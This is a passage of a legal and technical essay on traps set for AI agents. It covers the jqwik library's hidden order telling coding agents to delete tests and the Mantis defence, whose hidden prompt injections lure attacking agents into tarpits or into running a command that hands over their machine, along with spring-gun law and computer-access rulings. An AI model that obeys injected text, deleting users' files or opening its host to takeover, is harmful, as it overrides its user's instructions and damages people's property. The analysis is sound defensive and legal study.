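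But Link can still be to blame, because a person who deliberately takes advantage of someone's carelessness is responsible too. On Slashdot, one reader compared the line to a text file containing a command to wipe a disk, which is harmless until somebody runs it. Another replied that Link had put the text there because he believed agents would follow it. Link denies expecting that, but he chose to write an order to delete, and he sent it to every agent that ran the tests, in a function he had named printMessageForCodingAgents.

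### Open source, hidden output

The public source code does count in Link's favour. Malicious packages normally hide what they do from anyone reading the code, but Nesbitt observes that jqwik's code and the description of the change were in plain view and only the output was hidden. Link wasn't trying to avoid being identified, and he answered the complaint under his own name.

Hiding the line kept it from the person who most needed to see it, the programmer, who could have stopped the agent if an order to delete files had appeared on the screen. He says he hid it because he didn't want to look at it himself, and the documentation presents the hiding as a courtesy to human readers. That may well have been his motive, but Snyk points out that an attacker would also hide a destructive command from people while showing it to machines. A security team that finds such a line in its logs has to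 treat it as an attack until it knows better, and Batllet's colleagues had feared that someone had tampered with the library.

Nesbitt compares jqwik with older "protestware", software that its own maintainers change to make a political point. In January 2022, infinite loops replaced the contents of two JavaScript packages, colors and faker. Two months later, another package, node-ipc, began overwriting files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses. Other packages that spring displayed anti-war banners. Nesbitt considers jqwik closest to the banners because it only prints text, and thinks it is the first case of protestware whose text is aimed at a program. Security scanners look for behavior such as network calls and changes to files, so they would not be expected to flag a printed sentence.

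In its intended effect, however, jqwik is closer to node-ipc. Both were meant to destroy the files of people the maintainer had picked out by a rough sign, an IP address for node-ipc and the use of an agent for jqwik. Some of Link's critics on OSnews worried about this precedent, and one asked whether a maintainer would next target American users to protest against their president.

Gentler demonstrations are possible. A Slashdot reader recalled a developer who had published Ubuntu packages for personal use, then discovered that strangers were installing them. The developer sent out an update that replaced the default wallpaper with a message saying that the author could have taken over their computers and that they should not use untrusted sources. The update warned everyone who installed it without deleting any files.

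### How Mantis works

Mantis targets agents that are breaking into a computer, whereas Link's line targeted agents doing ordinary work. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis as a way to use an attacking agent's vulnerability to prompt injection against the attacker.

Mantis runs decoy services on the same machine as the real ones. One is a file server that accepts anonymous logins. Another is a web page with a login form open to SQL injection. The page displays a database error to make the flaw easy to spot. An agent looking for the easiest way in will tend to try the decoys first.

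Mantis adds the trap text to a decoy's reply only after the visitor has got in. Pasquini and colleagues reason that someone who exploits the decoy's flaw has probably come to do harm, and that an agent is easier to steer once its attack appears to be going well. The text therefore reads like encouragement to finish the attack. As in jqwik, formatting codes hide the text from people who view the reply on a terminal.

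The defender chooses in advance what the text should achieve. The milder choice is a tarpit, an endless tree of fake folders whose names suggest backups or stolen passwords. The defender can also list thousands of folders at each level, so that the model has to read more text at every step. The agents in the tests kept going deeper, although a human intruder would soon have seen that something was wrong.

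The more aggressive option is a counterstrike, in which the text gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender remote control of the agent's computer. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the defender could then collect information about the attacker, seize the machine or use it to enter the attacker's network.

### What the tests found

Pasquini and colleagues tested the defence against an automated version of PentestGPT, a program that suggests steps to a human security tester. They added a component that carried out the suggestions, and ran the resulting agent with two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The targets were three practice machines that the training site Hack The Box rates as very easy. The researchers chose easy machines because the agent often failed on harder ones even without the defence, and those failures would have made the defence look better than it was.

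The attacker won if it found a secret string on the machine within 30 rounds. Mantis won only if the attacker failed to find the string and the trap also achieved its aim. Each combination of machine, model, decoy and aim had ten runs. The totals below sum the results across the two models and three machines.

| Defence | Trap achieved its aim | Attacker found the string |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58 of 60 |
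| Counterstrike, file server | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Counterstrike, login page | 57 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Tarpit, file server | 55 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Tarpit, login page | 52 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

Pasquini and colleagues report that Mantis succeeded about 95.5% of the time and the attacker less than 5%. Their individual results give a slightly lower rate for Mantis, which won 224 of 240 runs (93%), while the attacker won 15 (6%). Either way the effect is very large, since the same agent almost never failed against an undefended machine.

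The counterstrike did better than the tarpit because it needs the agent to make only one mistake, whereas a tarpit has to keep the agent occupied round after round. But the tarpit already gave most of the protection, cutting the attacker's wins to 12 in 120 runs, while the counterstrike cut them to 3. Even this comparison overstates the counterstrike's advantage, because the test counted it as successful as soon as the defender had a working connection to the agent's computer, usually after four to six rounds. The test did not cover what the defender would then do to end the attack, or what else that might damage.

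The decoy file server caught more agents than the decoy login page, but it gives the defender worse grounds for striking back, because an anonymous login is weak evidence of a crime. Public file servers have long used anonymous logins to offer downloads to anybody, so an honest agent looking for a file might use one. Typing database commands into a login form is much harder to explain innocently, although a security tester with the owner's permission might do it.

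In their own experiments, Pasquini and colleagues attacked only practice machines and ran the attacking agent in virtual machines without direct internet access. They acknowledge that ethical and legal concerns limit where anyone can use the counterstrike, but they give more weight to the practical problem that a clever attacker can run the agent in a sealed-off environment with little to seize. They offer the tarpit as the more general defence. Yet they released Mantis as open-source software with both options, so whoever installs it decides when to strike back. Their design also assumes that the computer running the agent belongs to the attacker, which a defender usually cannot check before taking it over.

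These results are two years old and come from one agent and two models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Pasquini and colleagues expected attackers to adapt by filtering out known phrases or having a person supervise the agent, but thought even this would help defenders by making attacks more expensive. Tracebit's October tests, in which a full set of traps stopped four recent models but seldom stopped OpenAI's Astra, give some idea of how the milder half of Mantis might do today, though the traps were different from Mantis's. The old figures for the counterstrike are an even poorer guide to current models, which have had far more training to resist such instructions.

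### A public library and a private decoy

Link put his trap in jqwik, which he offers to everyone and which other people's software downloads automatically. Any agent that reads jqwik's test output can set off the trap, whether it works for a careless company or for a student with homework to finish. Mantis puts its text in a decoy on the defender's own machine and responds only after an agent gets into the decoy. That is a far better way of choosing whom to harm, at least with the login page.

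Mantis also has a better excuse for secrecy than Link had. It gives no warning, but an attacker who knew where the decoys were could tell the agent to avoid them. Link wanted people who used agents to go away, so he lost nothing by explaining his trap, and a full notice on the first day would have served him better than the vague one he published.

The counterstrike, however, can do more damage than jqwik's line. The worst likely result of jqwik's line was the loss of a project's tests and some of its code, much of which version control could restore. Someone who gains control of a computer through the counterstrike can read private messages, copy passwords or delete everything on it, including the files of people who share the machine and know nothing about the attack.

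If jqwik had openly printed only a request that agents not use it, the line would have been a notice most users could accept. With only its login page and tarpit, Mantis would be a delaying trap that few honest agents would meet. But if a maintainer put Mantis's counterstrike text into a popular library's test output, it could open thousands of strangers' computers to intrusion, and their security teams would have no reason to treat it differently from any other attack through a library.

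## What the law of spring guns and other protective devices allows

Johannes Link described the instruction in jqwik to delete tests as self-defence. For two centuries, courts have heard similar arguments from people who protected property with something that worked in their absence, such as a gun tied to a door, poisoned grain or a baited trap. No court seems to have ruled on a protective trap for AI agents, so these cases are the closest thing to law on the question, though they apply to Link only by analogy.

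Someone who makes this plea is claiming a privilege, a justification that makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful. The law professor Richard Epstein distinguishes privileges from ordinary precautions in *Property Rights on the Frontier* (Journal of Law, Economics & Policy, 2005). Anyone may lock a door or hire a bodyguard without giving a reason, but using force on somebody else requires a justification, which the law accepts only within narrow limits. A password that keeps agents out of a website is like a lock and needs no justification, but a website owner who makes an agent delete its user's files must justify doing so.

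### Guns in woods and gardens

A spring gun is rigged to fire when an intruder trips a wire or opens a door. In Ilott v. Wilkes (1820), an English landowner had hidden nine or ten of them in his wood. A man who knew about the guns went in to gather nuts, stepped on a wire and was wounded when a gun fired. The Court of King's Bench rejected his claim for damages.

The Supreme Court of Connecticut's *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840) summarizes the English judges' reasoning. They admitted that the landowner could not lawfully have wounded the trespasser in person. But Justice Holroyd held that a trespasser who knows about the guns and sets one off has fired it himself. Justice Best thought the guns were necessary when the gamekeepers were away, and feared that landowners who could not protect their game would leave the countryside.

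The ruling caused such an outcry that Parliament reversed it in 1827. The new Act made it a crime to set a spring gun or similar device in order to kill or seriously injure a trespasser, except inside a house at night to protect the house.

*Bird v Holbrook*, decided in 1828, concerned an injury from before the ban. Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden. After thieves took flowers and roots worth £20, he set up a spring gun with tripwires across the paths. Bird, who had no warning of the gun, went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun shot him. Bird sued and won. Justice Burrough pointed out that Holbrook could not even have detained Bird, and "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

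Best, by then Chief Justice, also found for Bird, although he had found against the nut-gatherer eight years earlier. *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) explains that he relied mainly on the lack of warning. A gun that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, so its owner must have wanted it to injure people.

### A farmhouse in Iowa and a garage in California

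The best-known American case is Katko v. Briney. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an Iowa farmhouse that had stood empty for ten years. After a series of break-ins, they boarded it up, posted "No Trespassing" signs and rigged a shotgun to a bedroom door. At Bertha's suggestion, Edward lowered the gun so it would hit an intruder in the legs instead of the stomach. Petersen notes in *Katko v. Briney* that an intruder could not see the gun from outside the bedroom and had no warning of it.

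In July 1967 Marvin Katko, who had already taken old bottles and jars from the house, came back for more and opened the door. The shot destroyed much of his lower leg, and he spent 40 days in hospital. He pleaded guilty to petty larceny and was fined $50. He sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Brineys sold 80 of their 120 acres to pay him.

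The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in 1971. The majority held that the law puts "a higher value upon human safety than upon mere rights in property". The Brineys therefore had no right to use such a gun to protect an empty house, even against a thief. Justice Larson dissented, as he thought the jury should have had to decide whether the Brineys meant to shoot an intruder or only to frighten one. Link's supporters could raise a similar question about intent, since Link says he never expected his line to work.

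Larson also objected to awarding punitive damages to someone injured while committing a serious crime. An Ohio court had already answered a similar complaint in *Allison v. Fiscus*, where a dynamite trap had injured a thief. It said that punishing criminals is mainly a matter for the law, and that an owner may use only reasonable and necessary force to protect property.

In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California applied similar reasoning to a criminal case. Don Ceballos lived above his garage, and a thief had stolen some of his tools. When he found new damage to the garage lock, he mounted a loaded pistol that would fire if the door opened a few inches. Two days later, two boys aged 16 and 15 broke the lock while he was out, and the bullet hit the older one in the face. Neither had a gun or a knife. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the court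 unanimously upheld the verdict.

Ceballos relied on an exception that many American courts had accepted. It protects the owner of a deadly device from liability if the owner, had he been present, could lawfully have shot the person it injured. The Supreme Court of California refused to apply the exception in criminal law, because an owner's guilt would then depend on who happened to open the door. It added that Ceballos would have lost even under the exception, because nobody was at home and so the boys were not endangering anyone's life.

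### What a device cannot do

Courts have two main objections to these devices. One is Burrough's point that setting up a device does not give an owner any new rights. An owner who meets a harmless trespasser must normally ask the person to leave, and may then use only mild force. The owner cannot use more force than that by leaving a spring gun while away.

The other objection is that a device can't distinguish between the people who set it off. The Supreme Court of California calls deadly devices "without mercy or discretion" and says they endanger children, firefighters and police officers. Bohlen and Burns cite a Virginia case in which a spring gun killed a policeman trying a shop's door, and a jury found the shopkeeper guilty of murder. A device also can't adjust its force to the intruder or give a last warning.

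For the same reason, courts are less willing to excuse mistakes by the owner of a device. A person who shoots a supposed burglar may escape liability for an honest and reasonable mistake. In 1921, a South Carolina court denied that defence to the owner of a spring gun. Bohlen and Burns think the court was right, because a person on the spot might have realised that the visitor was harmless, even if the circumstances looked suspicious.

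Like someone who sets a spring gun, a site owner who booby-traps content seldom knows who will trigger the trap. If courts treated the two alike, and a trap caused an agent that was not an abusive scraper to lose its user's files, the owner could not use as a defence the fact that most agents on the site were abusive scrapers.

### Devices that cannot kill

Text meant to trap AI agents rarely endangers anyone's life, so it is closer to barbed wire and spiked railings than to spring guns. Courts have been much more lenient about wire and railings than about guns. In an 1899 Massachusetts case, a landowner had put up a barbed wire fence to stop people from using the land as a short cut. The court held that the landowner owed nothing to a trespasser injured by the wire.

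A landowner may put up a barbed-wire fence but could not lawfully stand at the boundary and scratch people with wire. Bohlen and Burns therefore doubt that the law has any general rule against doing indirectly what one may not do directly. A device may do slightly more harm than its owner could lawfully do in person when the owner can't patrol the whole boundary, the injury is slight, and everybody knows that such fences exist. Burrough's principle limits how much more harm the device may do.

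Later lawyers turned this into a test. The Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute published by the American Law Institute in 1962, contains it in section 3.06(5), and some states have adopted it. Under the Tennessee Code's *Use of device to protect property* (1989), which follows it closely, a person may use a device to protect property only if it meets three conditions:

- The device is not designed to cause death or serious bodily injury, and the person does not know it to create a substantial risk of either.
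- Using it to keep people out is reasonable in the circumstances as the person believes them to be.
- Either people customarily use such a device for this purpose, or the person takes reasonable care to let probable intruders know about it.

Section 84 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the same institute's summary of American law on civil wrongs, sets much the same conditions for compensation claims. Bohlen and Burns give an earlier version of the test for unusual devices, which also requires that the likely injury not be disproportionately great compared with the value of what the device protects.

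People who never meant to intrude have stronger claims. Many courts have made landowners pay for cattle that strayed from a road and got caught in loosely strung barbed wire, but these courts accept a fence built to do as little harm and give as much warning as possible. Bohlen and Burns compare this with self-defence, where a person who shoots at an attacker and hits a passer-by is liable only if the shot created an undue risk to others. By this standard, a trap's owner could be excused for an occasional accident, but not for a danger that a more careful design would have removed.

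### Poisoned meal, baited traps and dog-spears

The tests above concern injuries to people, but the victims of an AI trap mostly lose money, time or files. Old disputes about animals are a better match, because an animal is property that can wander onto a stranger's land without its owner's knowledge.

In the Connecticut case of 1840, a neighbour's fowls trespassed in a man's garden and damaged it. He warned the neighbour, then scattered poisoned meal, which killed the birds. The Supreme Court of Connecticut thought the warning sufficient but still held him liable. He could have driven the birds out, or seized and held them. He could also have sued, which would probably have prevented further trespass.

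The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a cow wandered into a sugar works and died from drinking maple syrup. The syrup's owner was using the property in the ordinary way and had not meant to harm the cow. A security blog that prints examples of malicious instructions is like the sugar works if an agent happens to obey one. Link's line is more like the poisoned meal, because he wrote it for agents and it had no other use in the software.

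Under the 1808 English case Townsend v. Wathen, a person who baits a fox trap with meat smelly enough to attract a neighbour's dog or cat is liable if the trap kills or injures the animal (Weir, *The Law On Cat Killing*). According to a judge's fuller account, quoted in Meehan's *Trapping Dogs And Cats*, the trap's owner is liable even without any wish to harm that particular neighbour, and also for animals tempted in from a public road.

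English courts were more generous to landowners who used no bait. In Deane v. Clayton (1817), a dog chasing a hare ran onto a dog-spear, a spike that the landowner had fixed to a tree to protect his game by killing dogs and foxes. The judges split evenly and gave no judgment. In Jordin v. Crump (1841), a dog left a public footpath to chase a rabbit and died on a similar spear. The dog's owner, who had notice of the spears, lost his case. The 1827 ban did not help him because it did not cover devices that could injure only animals.

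Courts in Connecticut and England gave opposite answers, within about a year of each other, on whether a warned owner must bear the loss of a straying animal. The poisoned meal and the smelly meat worked by attracting animals, whereas a dog-spear does nothing to attract a dog. This difference may matter for AI agents because text addressed to them is closer to bait, particularly on a page that they have good reason to visit.

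### Applying the tests to three traps

NetworkManager's request that bots include an obscure word in their messages easily passes the test for protective devices. It can't injure anyone, and it saves volunteers' time with almost no burden on the user. Few projects do this, so it isn't customary yet, but anyone can open the file that contains the request. The maintainers could also lawfully ask each contributor the same thing in person. They may not even need a privilege, since asking visitors to identify themselves is not normally a wrong.

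A trap that stops an agent needs more justification. Tracebit's context bomb, the decoy password that makes an intruder's agent refuse to continue, can't normally hurt anyone physically, but a company should not use it where an honest agent might halt halfway through repairing a hospital's systems. Making an intruder stop is about the mildest thing an owner could do in person. Stopping the agent is also reasonable because an ordinary decoy leaves defenders little time to react. The justification is weakest on notice. Decoy passwords are an established security practice, but text that stops agents is new, so the company should tell people who log in that the account contains it.

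The same text on a public web page would be much harder to defend. Bohlen and Burns found no case in which an owner had put a dangerous barrier across the prepared entrance to a property. They thought such an owner should be liable to people with permission to enter, unless the owner had made sure those people knew about the barrier. A public page is more like an entrance than a boundary, and many of the agents that visit it are doing ordinary tasks for people. Whether an agent can ever trespass on a public page is a separate question.

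jqwik 1.10.0 meets the first of Tennessee's conditions, because deleting a project's tests injures nobody's body. But so would almost any trap that destroys data, which suggests that this condition is of little use for software. The trap fails the others. Somebody who runs jqwik in their own project is not entering Link's property, so there was nobody to keep out. A request to leave would have given him the same protection, and the possible loss was out of proportion to any harm the agents were doing to the library.

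Link also gave no adequate warning, because his first notice left out the order to delete, and such an order is not customary. Under the Connecticut decision, even a full warning would not have been enough, because Link could not lawfully have walked into a user's office and deleted the tests himself.

### Warning someone who never sees the page

According to Bohlen and Burns, a warning serves to deter most intruders and to provide evidence that the owner wants to protect the property, not to hurt people. If an owner deliberately gives no warning, a court may conclude, as Best did in *Bird v Holbrook*, that the owner meant to hurt someone.

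The Tennessee Code requires the owner to make known only that the device is in use, not where it is, so a warning need not spoil the trap. The nut-gatherer in Ilott knew that there were guns in the wood but not where the wires ran. A website could likewise announce that some of its pages contain text meant to stop AI agents, without listing the pages. This would work well for anyone who wants agents to stay away, but less well for a trap meant to catch rule-breakers, such as ICML's hidden phrases, because a cheat who knows about the trap will look for it.

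The harder problem is getting the warning to a person. A dog owner who sees a warning sign can put the dog on a lead, but the user of an AI agent may never see the page, because the agent reads it and reports back. The text extractor may also remove the warning before the agent reads the page.

Software gives people more chances to see a notice than a web page does, because somebody usually decides to install it. A maintainer can put a warning in the release notes, on the download page and in the installer. These warnings still don't reach everyone, since many projects adopt new versions with little or no review, as the jqwik affair showed.

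Whoever sets the trap could also warn the agent itself. The law of fences offers a precedent. Bohlen and Burns mention statutes that required a board along the top of barbed wire fences beside roads, mainly for cattle, which could see a board more easily than a wire. The equivalent for an agent would be a plain sentence with a description of what lies ahead and a request to stop and tell its user. It would go before the trap, in text that extractors keep.

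Agents seem to notice warnings, since the intruding agents in Tracebit's tests did far worse after being warned that they might meet deception. But an agent trained to distrust text on web pages may ignore honest warnings as well as dishonest ones. A cautious trap-setter would therefore also use a method that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, such as requiring a person to accept the conditions before the page opens.

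A warning to an agent may not count as a warning to its user. Courts often treat what an employee learns at work as something the employer knows, but that rule was made for people, who can have a duty to pass the information on. Whether it extends to a program is an open question. A trap-setter who relied on the rule would also find it hard to reconcile with a trap that depends on the agent's confusion, because they would be claiming that the agent understood the page well enough to inform its user but not well enough to recognise that an order came from a stranger.

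Even a warning that reaches the user doesn't justify every harm. The Supreme Court of Connecticut pointed out that if knowing the danger justified any injury that followed, the state could punish every offence with death, because an offender can always avoid the punishment by obeying the law. Bohlen and Burns similarly hold that advance notice may replace the warning an owner would have given on the spot, but can't permit harm far beyond what the owner could have done in person.

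### Where the analogy breaks down

In Katko, the Iowa court ranked human safety above property. That is a strong argument against a spring gun, but it doesn't help us weigh a site's copied articles against a user's deleted files. Both are property of a sort, so a user who lost files could not win by citing Katko alone.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong quotes the Model Penal Code's general rule on protecting property, which allows force against a person to protect land or "tangible, movable property". A trap that deletes a file doesn't use force against a person, and an article on a website is neither land nor a movable object. A court might extend this privilege to such a trap, but a trap-setter can't count on it. Without a privilege, deliberately destroying somebody else's data is much harder to defend.

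A spring gun also fires when the wire moves, whereas text does nothing unless a model acts on it. Some of Link's supporters emphasized this difference, and their argument resembles Holroyd's claim that the nut-gatherer had fired the gun himself. The Supreme Court of Connecticut answered Holroyd with a hypothetical case in which a man sets a spring gun in a field where his neighbour has a right of way, and the neighbour, knowing of the gun, crosses the field and trips the wire. Everyone agreed that the man would be liable, even though the neighbour set off the gun just as the nut-gatherer did. The court concluded that liability depends on whether the trespass justified the injury, not on who moved the wire.

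By the same reasoning, someone who sets a trap for an agent can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the agent ran the command. Townsend supports this, since the dogs walked into the baited traps on their own. The judge thought that a dog could not resist the smell of meat, whereas most current models can resist most injected text, but this difference only makes the harm less likely. The trap-setter is still responsible when an agent does follow the text, just as a man who puts out poison is responsible for the hen that eats it, even if the other hens leave it alone.

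An operator's carelessness does not necessarily excuse the trap-setter either. Bohlen and Burns say courts have never accepted a victim's carelessness as a defence for someone who exploited it to injure the victim on purpose. They were writing about bodily injury. For lost files, the rules on damages determine how far an operator's carelessness should reduce the compensation.

The analogy is weakest when the trap does damage outside the trap-setter's property. Holbrook's gun could hurt only people who came into his garden. Link's line travelled with the library to the user's own computer, where the agent would have deleted the user's tests. The rules on devices allow an owner to keep people out, but give no obvious support for damaging something on those people's own premises. This also counts against Mantis's counterstrike, which takes over the attacker's computer. An endless maze of pages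 stays on the trap-setter's server, though the agent's operator pays for exploring it.

Software may be easier to defend than the Brineys' shotgun in one respect, because it can respond differently to different visitors. Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, considers what Katko means for machines that guard property, which could in principle do the same. Some traps for agents already do so in a simple way. Cloudflare shows its maze only to suspected crawlers, and Mantis acts only after a visitor has entered a decoy. The objection that a device can't distinguish between visitors is therefore weaker against them than against jqwik, which printed the same instruction for everyone. But even a selective trap responds only to the agent's behaviour, and can't detect who the user is or what else is on the computer.

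### Posner's argument for weighing costs

While the Brineys' appeal was pending, the legal scholar Richard Posner proposed a different approach in *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* (1971). He argued that courts should look for the rule that leaves both sides best off in total, after counting injuries, thefts and the cost of precautions, rather than ban deadly devices outright or allow them freely. He saw *Bird v Holbrook* as a conflict between two useful activities, growing tulips and keeping peafowl. Protecting only the tulips would make it dangerous to recover a stray bird, but protecting only the birds' owners would expose the tulips to thieves.

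On this view, a court should consider how valuable the property is, how dangerous the device is and what warning the owner gave. It should also consider whether the police and courts offer adequate protection, and what it would cost to guard the property another way. A spring gun might then be reasonable for protecting a remote warehouse full of valuable goods but not a shed full of old jars.

The Supreme Court of California cited Posner's article as a contrary view and relied instead on "the supreme value of human life". Bohlen and Burns had argued long before that society's interest in life differs in kind, not just in degree, from its interest in property. If they are right, protecting property could never justify a spring gun, whatever the property is worth, and Posner's calculation doesn't apply. Krier (1996) is more sympathetic to Posner. In *Capture and Counteraction*, he finds the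 article illuminating about self-help in general but limited in what it covers.

Any such calculation should also include an advantage of self-help that Krier identifies, which is that a person who is allowed to act first leaves the other side with the slow and expensive task of suing. A maintainer who plants a trap gets this advantage over every user it harms. The user has to work out why the files disappeared, find the line responsible, and decide whether the loss is worth a lawsuit, perhaps in another country.

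The main objection to Posner's method mostly disappears when the loss is money or data, because these can be weighed against what the trap protects. The method therefore suits AI traps better than spring guns. It supports placing a context bomb in a private account, since the bomb stopped most of the attacks in Tracebit's tests and usually does no more to an honest user than interrupt a task. It counts against Link's first trap, because the possible losses were large and the protection was slight.

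Instead of banning a device or allowing it freely, the law could let people use it but make them compensate any innocent people it harms. In the Journal of Law, Economics & Policy, Bruce Smith draws on the spring-gun debate to propose a similar rule for counterattacks on computers. Such a rule would make people who set traps consider the innocent people they might harm as well as their intended targets.

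But to weigh a trap's possible harms, someone has to estimate them before setting it. That is easy for an odd word in a commit message, but close to impossible for an instruction to delete files on computers its author has never seen.

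## Whether the agent was an intruder at all

Landowners who set spring guns could usually say that the person they shot had no right to be there. Johannes Link could not say that about a programmer who had installed jqwik, and many site owners cannot say it about the agents that read their pages. A privilege to repel intruders does not cover harm to invited visitors, as the Connecticut court illustrated with its example of the neighbour with a right of way.

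If an agent had permission to access the booby-trapped content, the trap-setter needs a justification other than intrusion, such as a rule the user had accepted. ICML's hidden phrases depend on this kind of justification.

### Gates up or down

In the United States, much of the law on permission to use a computer comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal computer-crime statute. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or who "exceeds authorized access", and lets victims sue. For years it was unclear whether those words covered only hacking, or also breaking a website's terms, or even visiting a site against its owner's wishes.

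The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a government database for private reasons, although his employer let him use it only for work. The Court held that this was not a crime under the CFAA. *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (Kerr, 2021) explains the Court's test, which it called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular part of it such as a folder or database. Van Buren could enter the database, and his employer's rule about his reasons for using it did not change that.

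Orin Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to read the statute narrowly, concludes that the statute is about trespass and does not make it a crime to violate terms of service. The Court was less clear about what counts as a gate. It suggested in one footnote that the test is whether the visitor's credentials, such as a password, let them in, but in another it left open whether a contract or policy can be a gate too. Kerr prefers the password test. He distinguishes real barriers from "speed bumps", which hinder visitors without shutting them out, and admits that the line depends partly on what people generally regard as somebody else's private space.

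### Public pages and notices to bots

A year later, in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test to public web pages. A data company called hiQ had been copying public LinkedIn profiles and selling analyses based on them, and it continued after LinkedIn sent a letter demanding that it stop. According to the ruling, LinkedIn blocked about 95 million automated attempts to copy its data every day. Its robots.txt file also barred all bots except those it had approved, such as Google's.

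The court nevertheless upheld a temporary order that stopped LinkedIn from shutting hiQ out. According to *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), the judges asked whether hiQ had done something like breaking and entering, and thought that the CFAA protects only information that an owner has made private by requiring permission to see it. Anyone with a browser can open a public page, so the computer that hosts it "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place", as quoted in National Law Review's *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*.

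hiQ was a commercial scraper that had ignored a direct order to leave, so an agent that opens one page for its user has an even better case. But the judges decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions, which was enough for a temporary order. hiQ also lost in the end. Later in 2022, the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case finished with a judgment against it.

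A site's owner uses a robots.txt file to list the bots that may visit and the pages they may open, but the server will normally still send a page to a bot that ignores the file. Owners wrote these files mainly for crawlers, which move through a site by themselves, so it is often unclear whether a file covers an agent that a person has sent to one page. An owner can remove that doubt by naming such agents. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon did this in August 2025, when it added Google's browsing agent, Project Mariner, to the bots that its file excludes.

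Terms of use can go further because they can form a contract, but they bind only visitors who have agreed to them. Somebody who ticked a box when opening an account has agreed, but somebody whose agent read a public page with a link to the terms at the bottom may not have. If a visitor breaks terms they accepted, the owner can close the account or sue. After Van Buren, the breach probably does not make the visitor a trespasser under the CFAA, though a footnote in the Court's opinion leaves some doubt.

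In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), California's highest court held that a former Intel employee who sent thousands of unwanted emails had not trespassed under tort law, because the emails didn't damage Intel's computers or make them work worse. By that rule, a scraper that slows down a public site could be trespassing in California, but an agent that reads one article almost certainly is not.

### A customer's agent behind the login

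A password-protected account has a gate, but it is harder to say whether a customer may take an AI agent through it when the site objects. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out both before and after Comet's release. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California law.

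In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* explains that the judge relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures had kept using Facebook accounts, with the account holders' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that this consent was not enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own permission.

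The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect and threw it out on 4 August. The court's reasoning depends on how the Assistant works, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

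The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges took that word to mean a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as writing that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Accessing a computer means entering it, and the customer enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and returning instructions.

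The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, its customers might be committing a crime by helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that.

This narrow ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on agents acting for users. The judges confined it to the Assistant and to the meaning of "access", and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. An agent that logs in from its developer's own servers would raise the question of access again, because the developer's computers would be contacting the site. The ruling also doesn't stop Amazon from setting terms for its customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who adds his comments to McCarthy's article, points out that if the customers are the ones entering, Amazon may have claims against them. IAPP's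 *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* similarly notes that Amazon's rules on agents apply to users who deploy an agent, not to companies like Perplexity.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, and a software industry association supported the request. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the association as saying the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied Amazon's request on 10 September.

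Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Since the ruling depended on what those servers do, proof of this could reopen the question of who enters Amazon.

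### The shop's choice and the shopper's

Amazon argues that a business may decide whom it deals with. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she thinks should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. Amazon also says Perplexity hides its agent. A browser identifies itself to a site with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal the Assistant. Sites cannot easily apply their rules to agents they do not recognise. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome to "covertly intrude" into the store.

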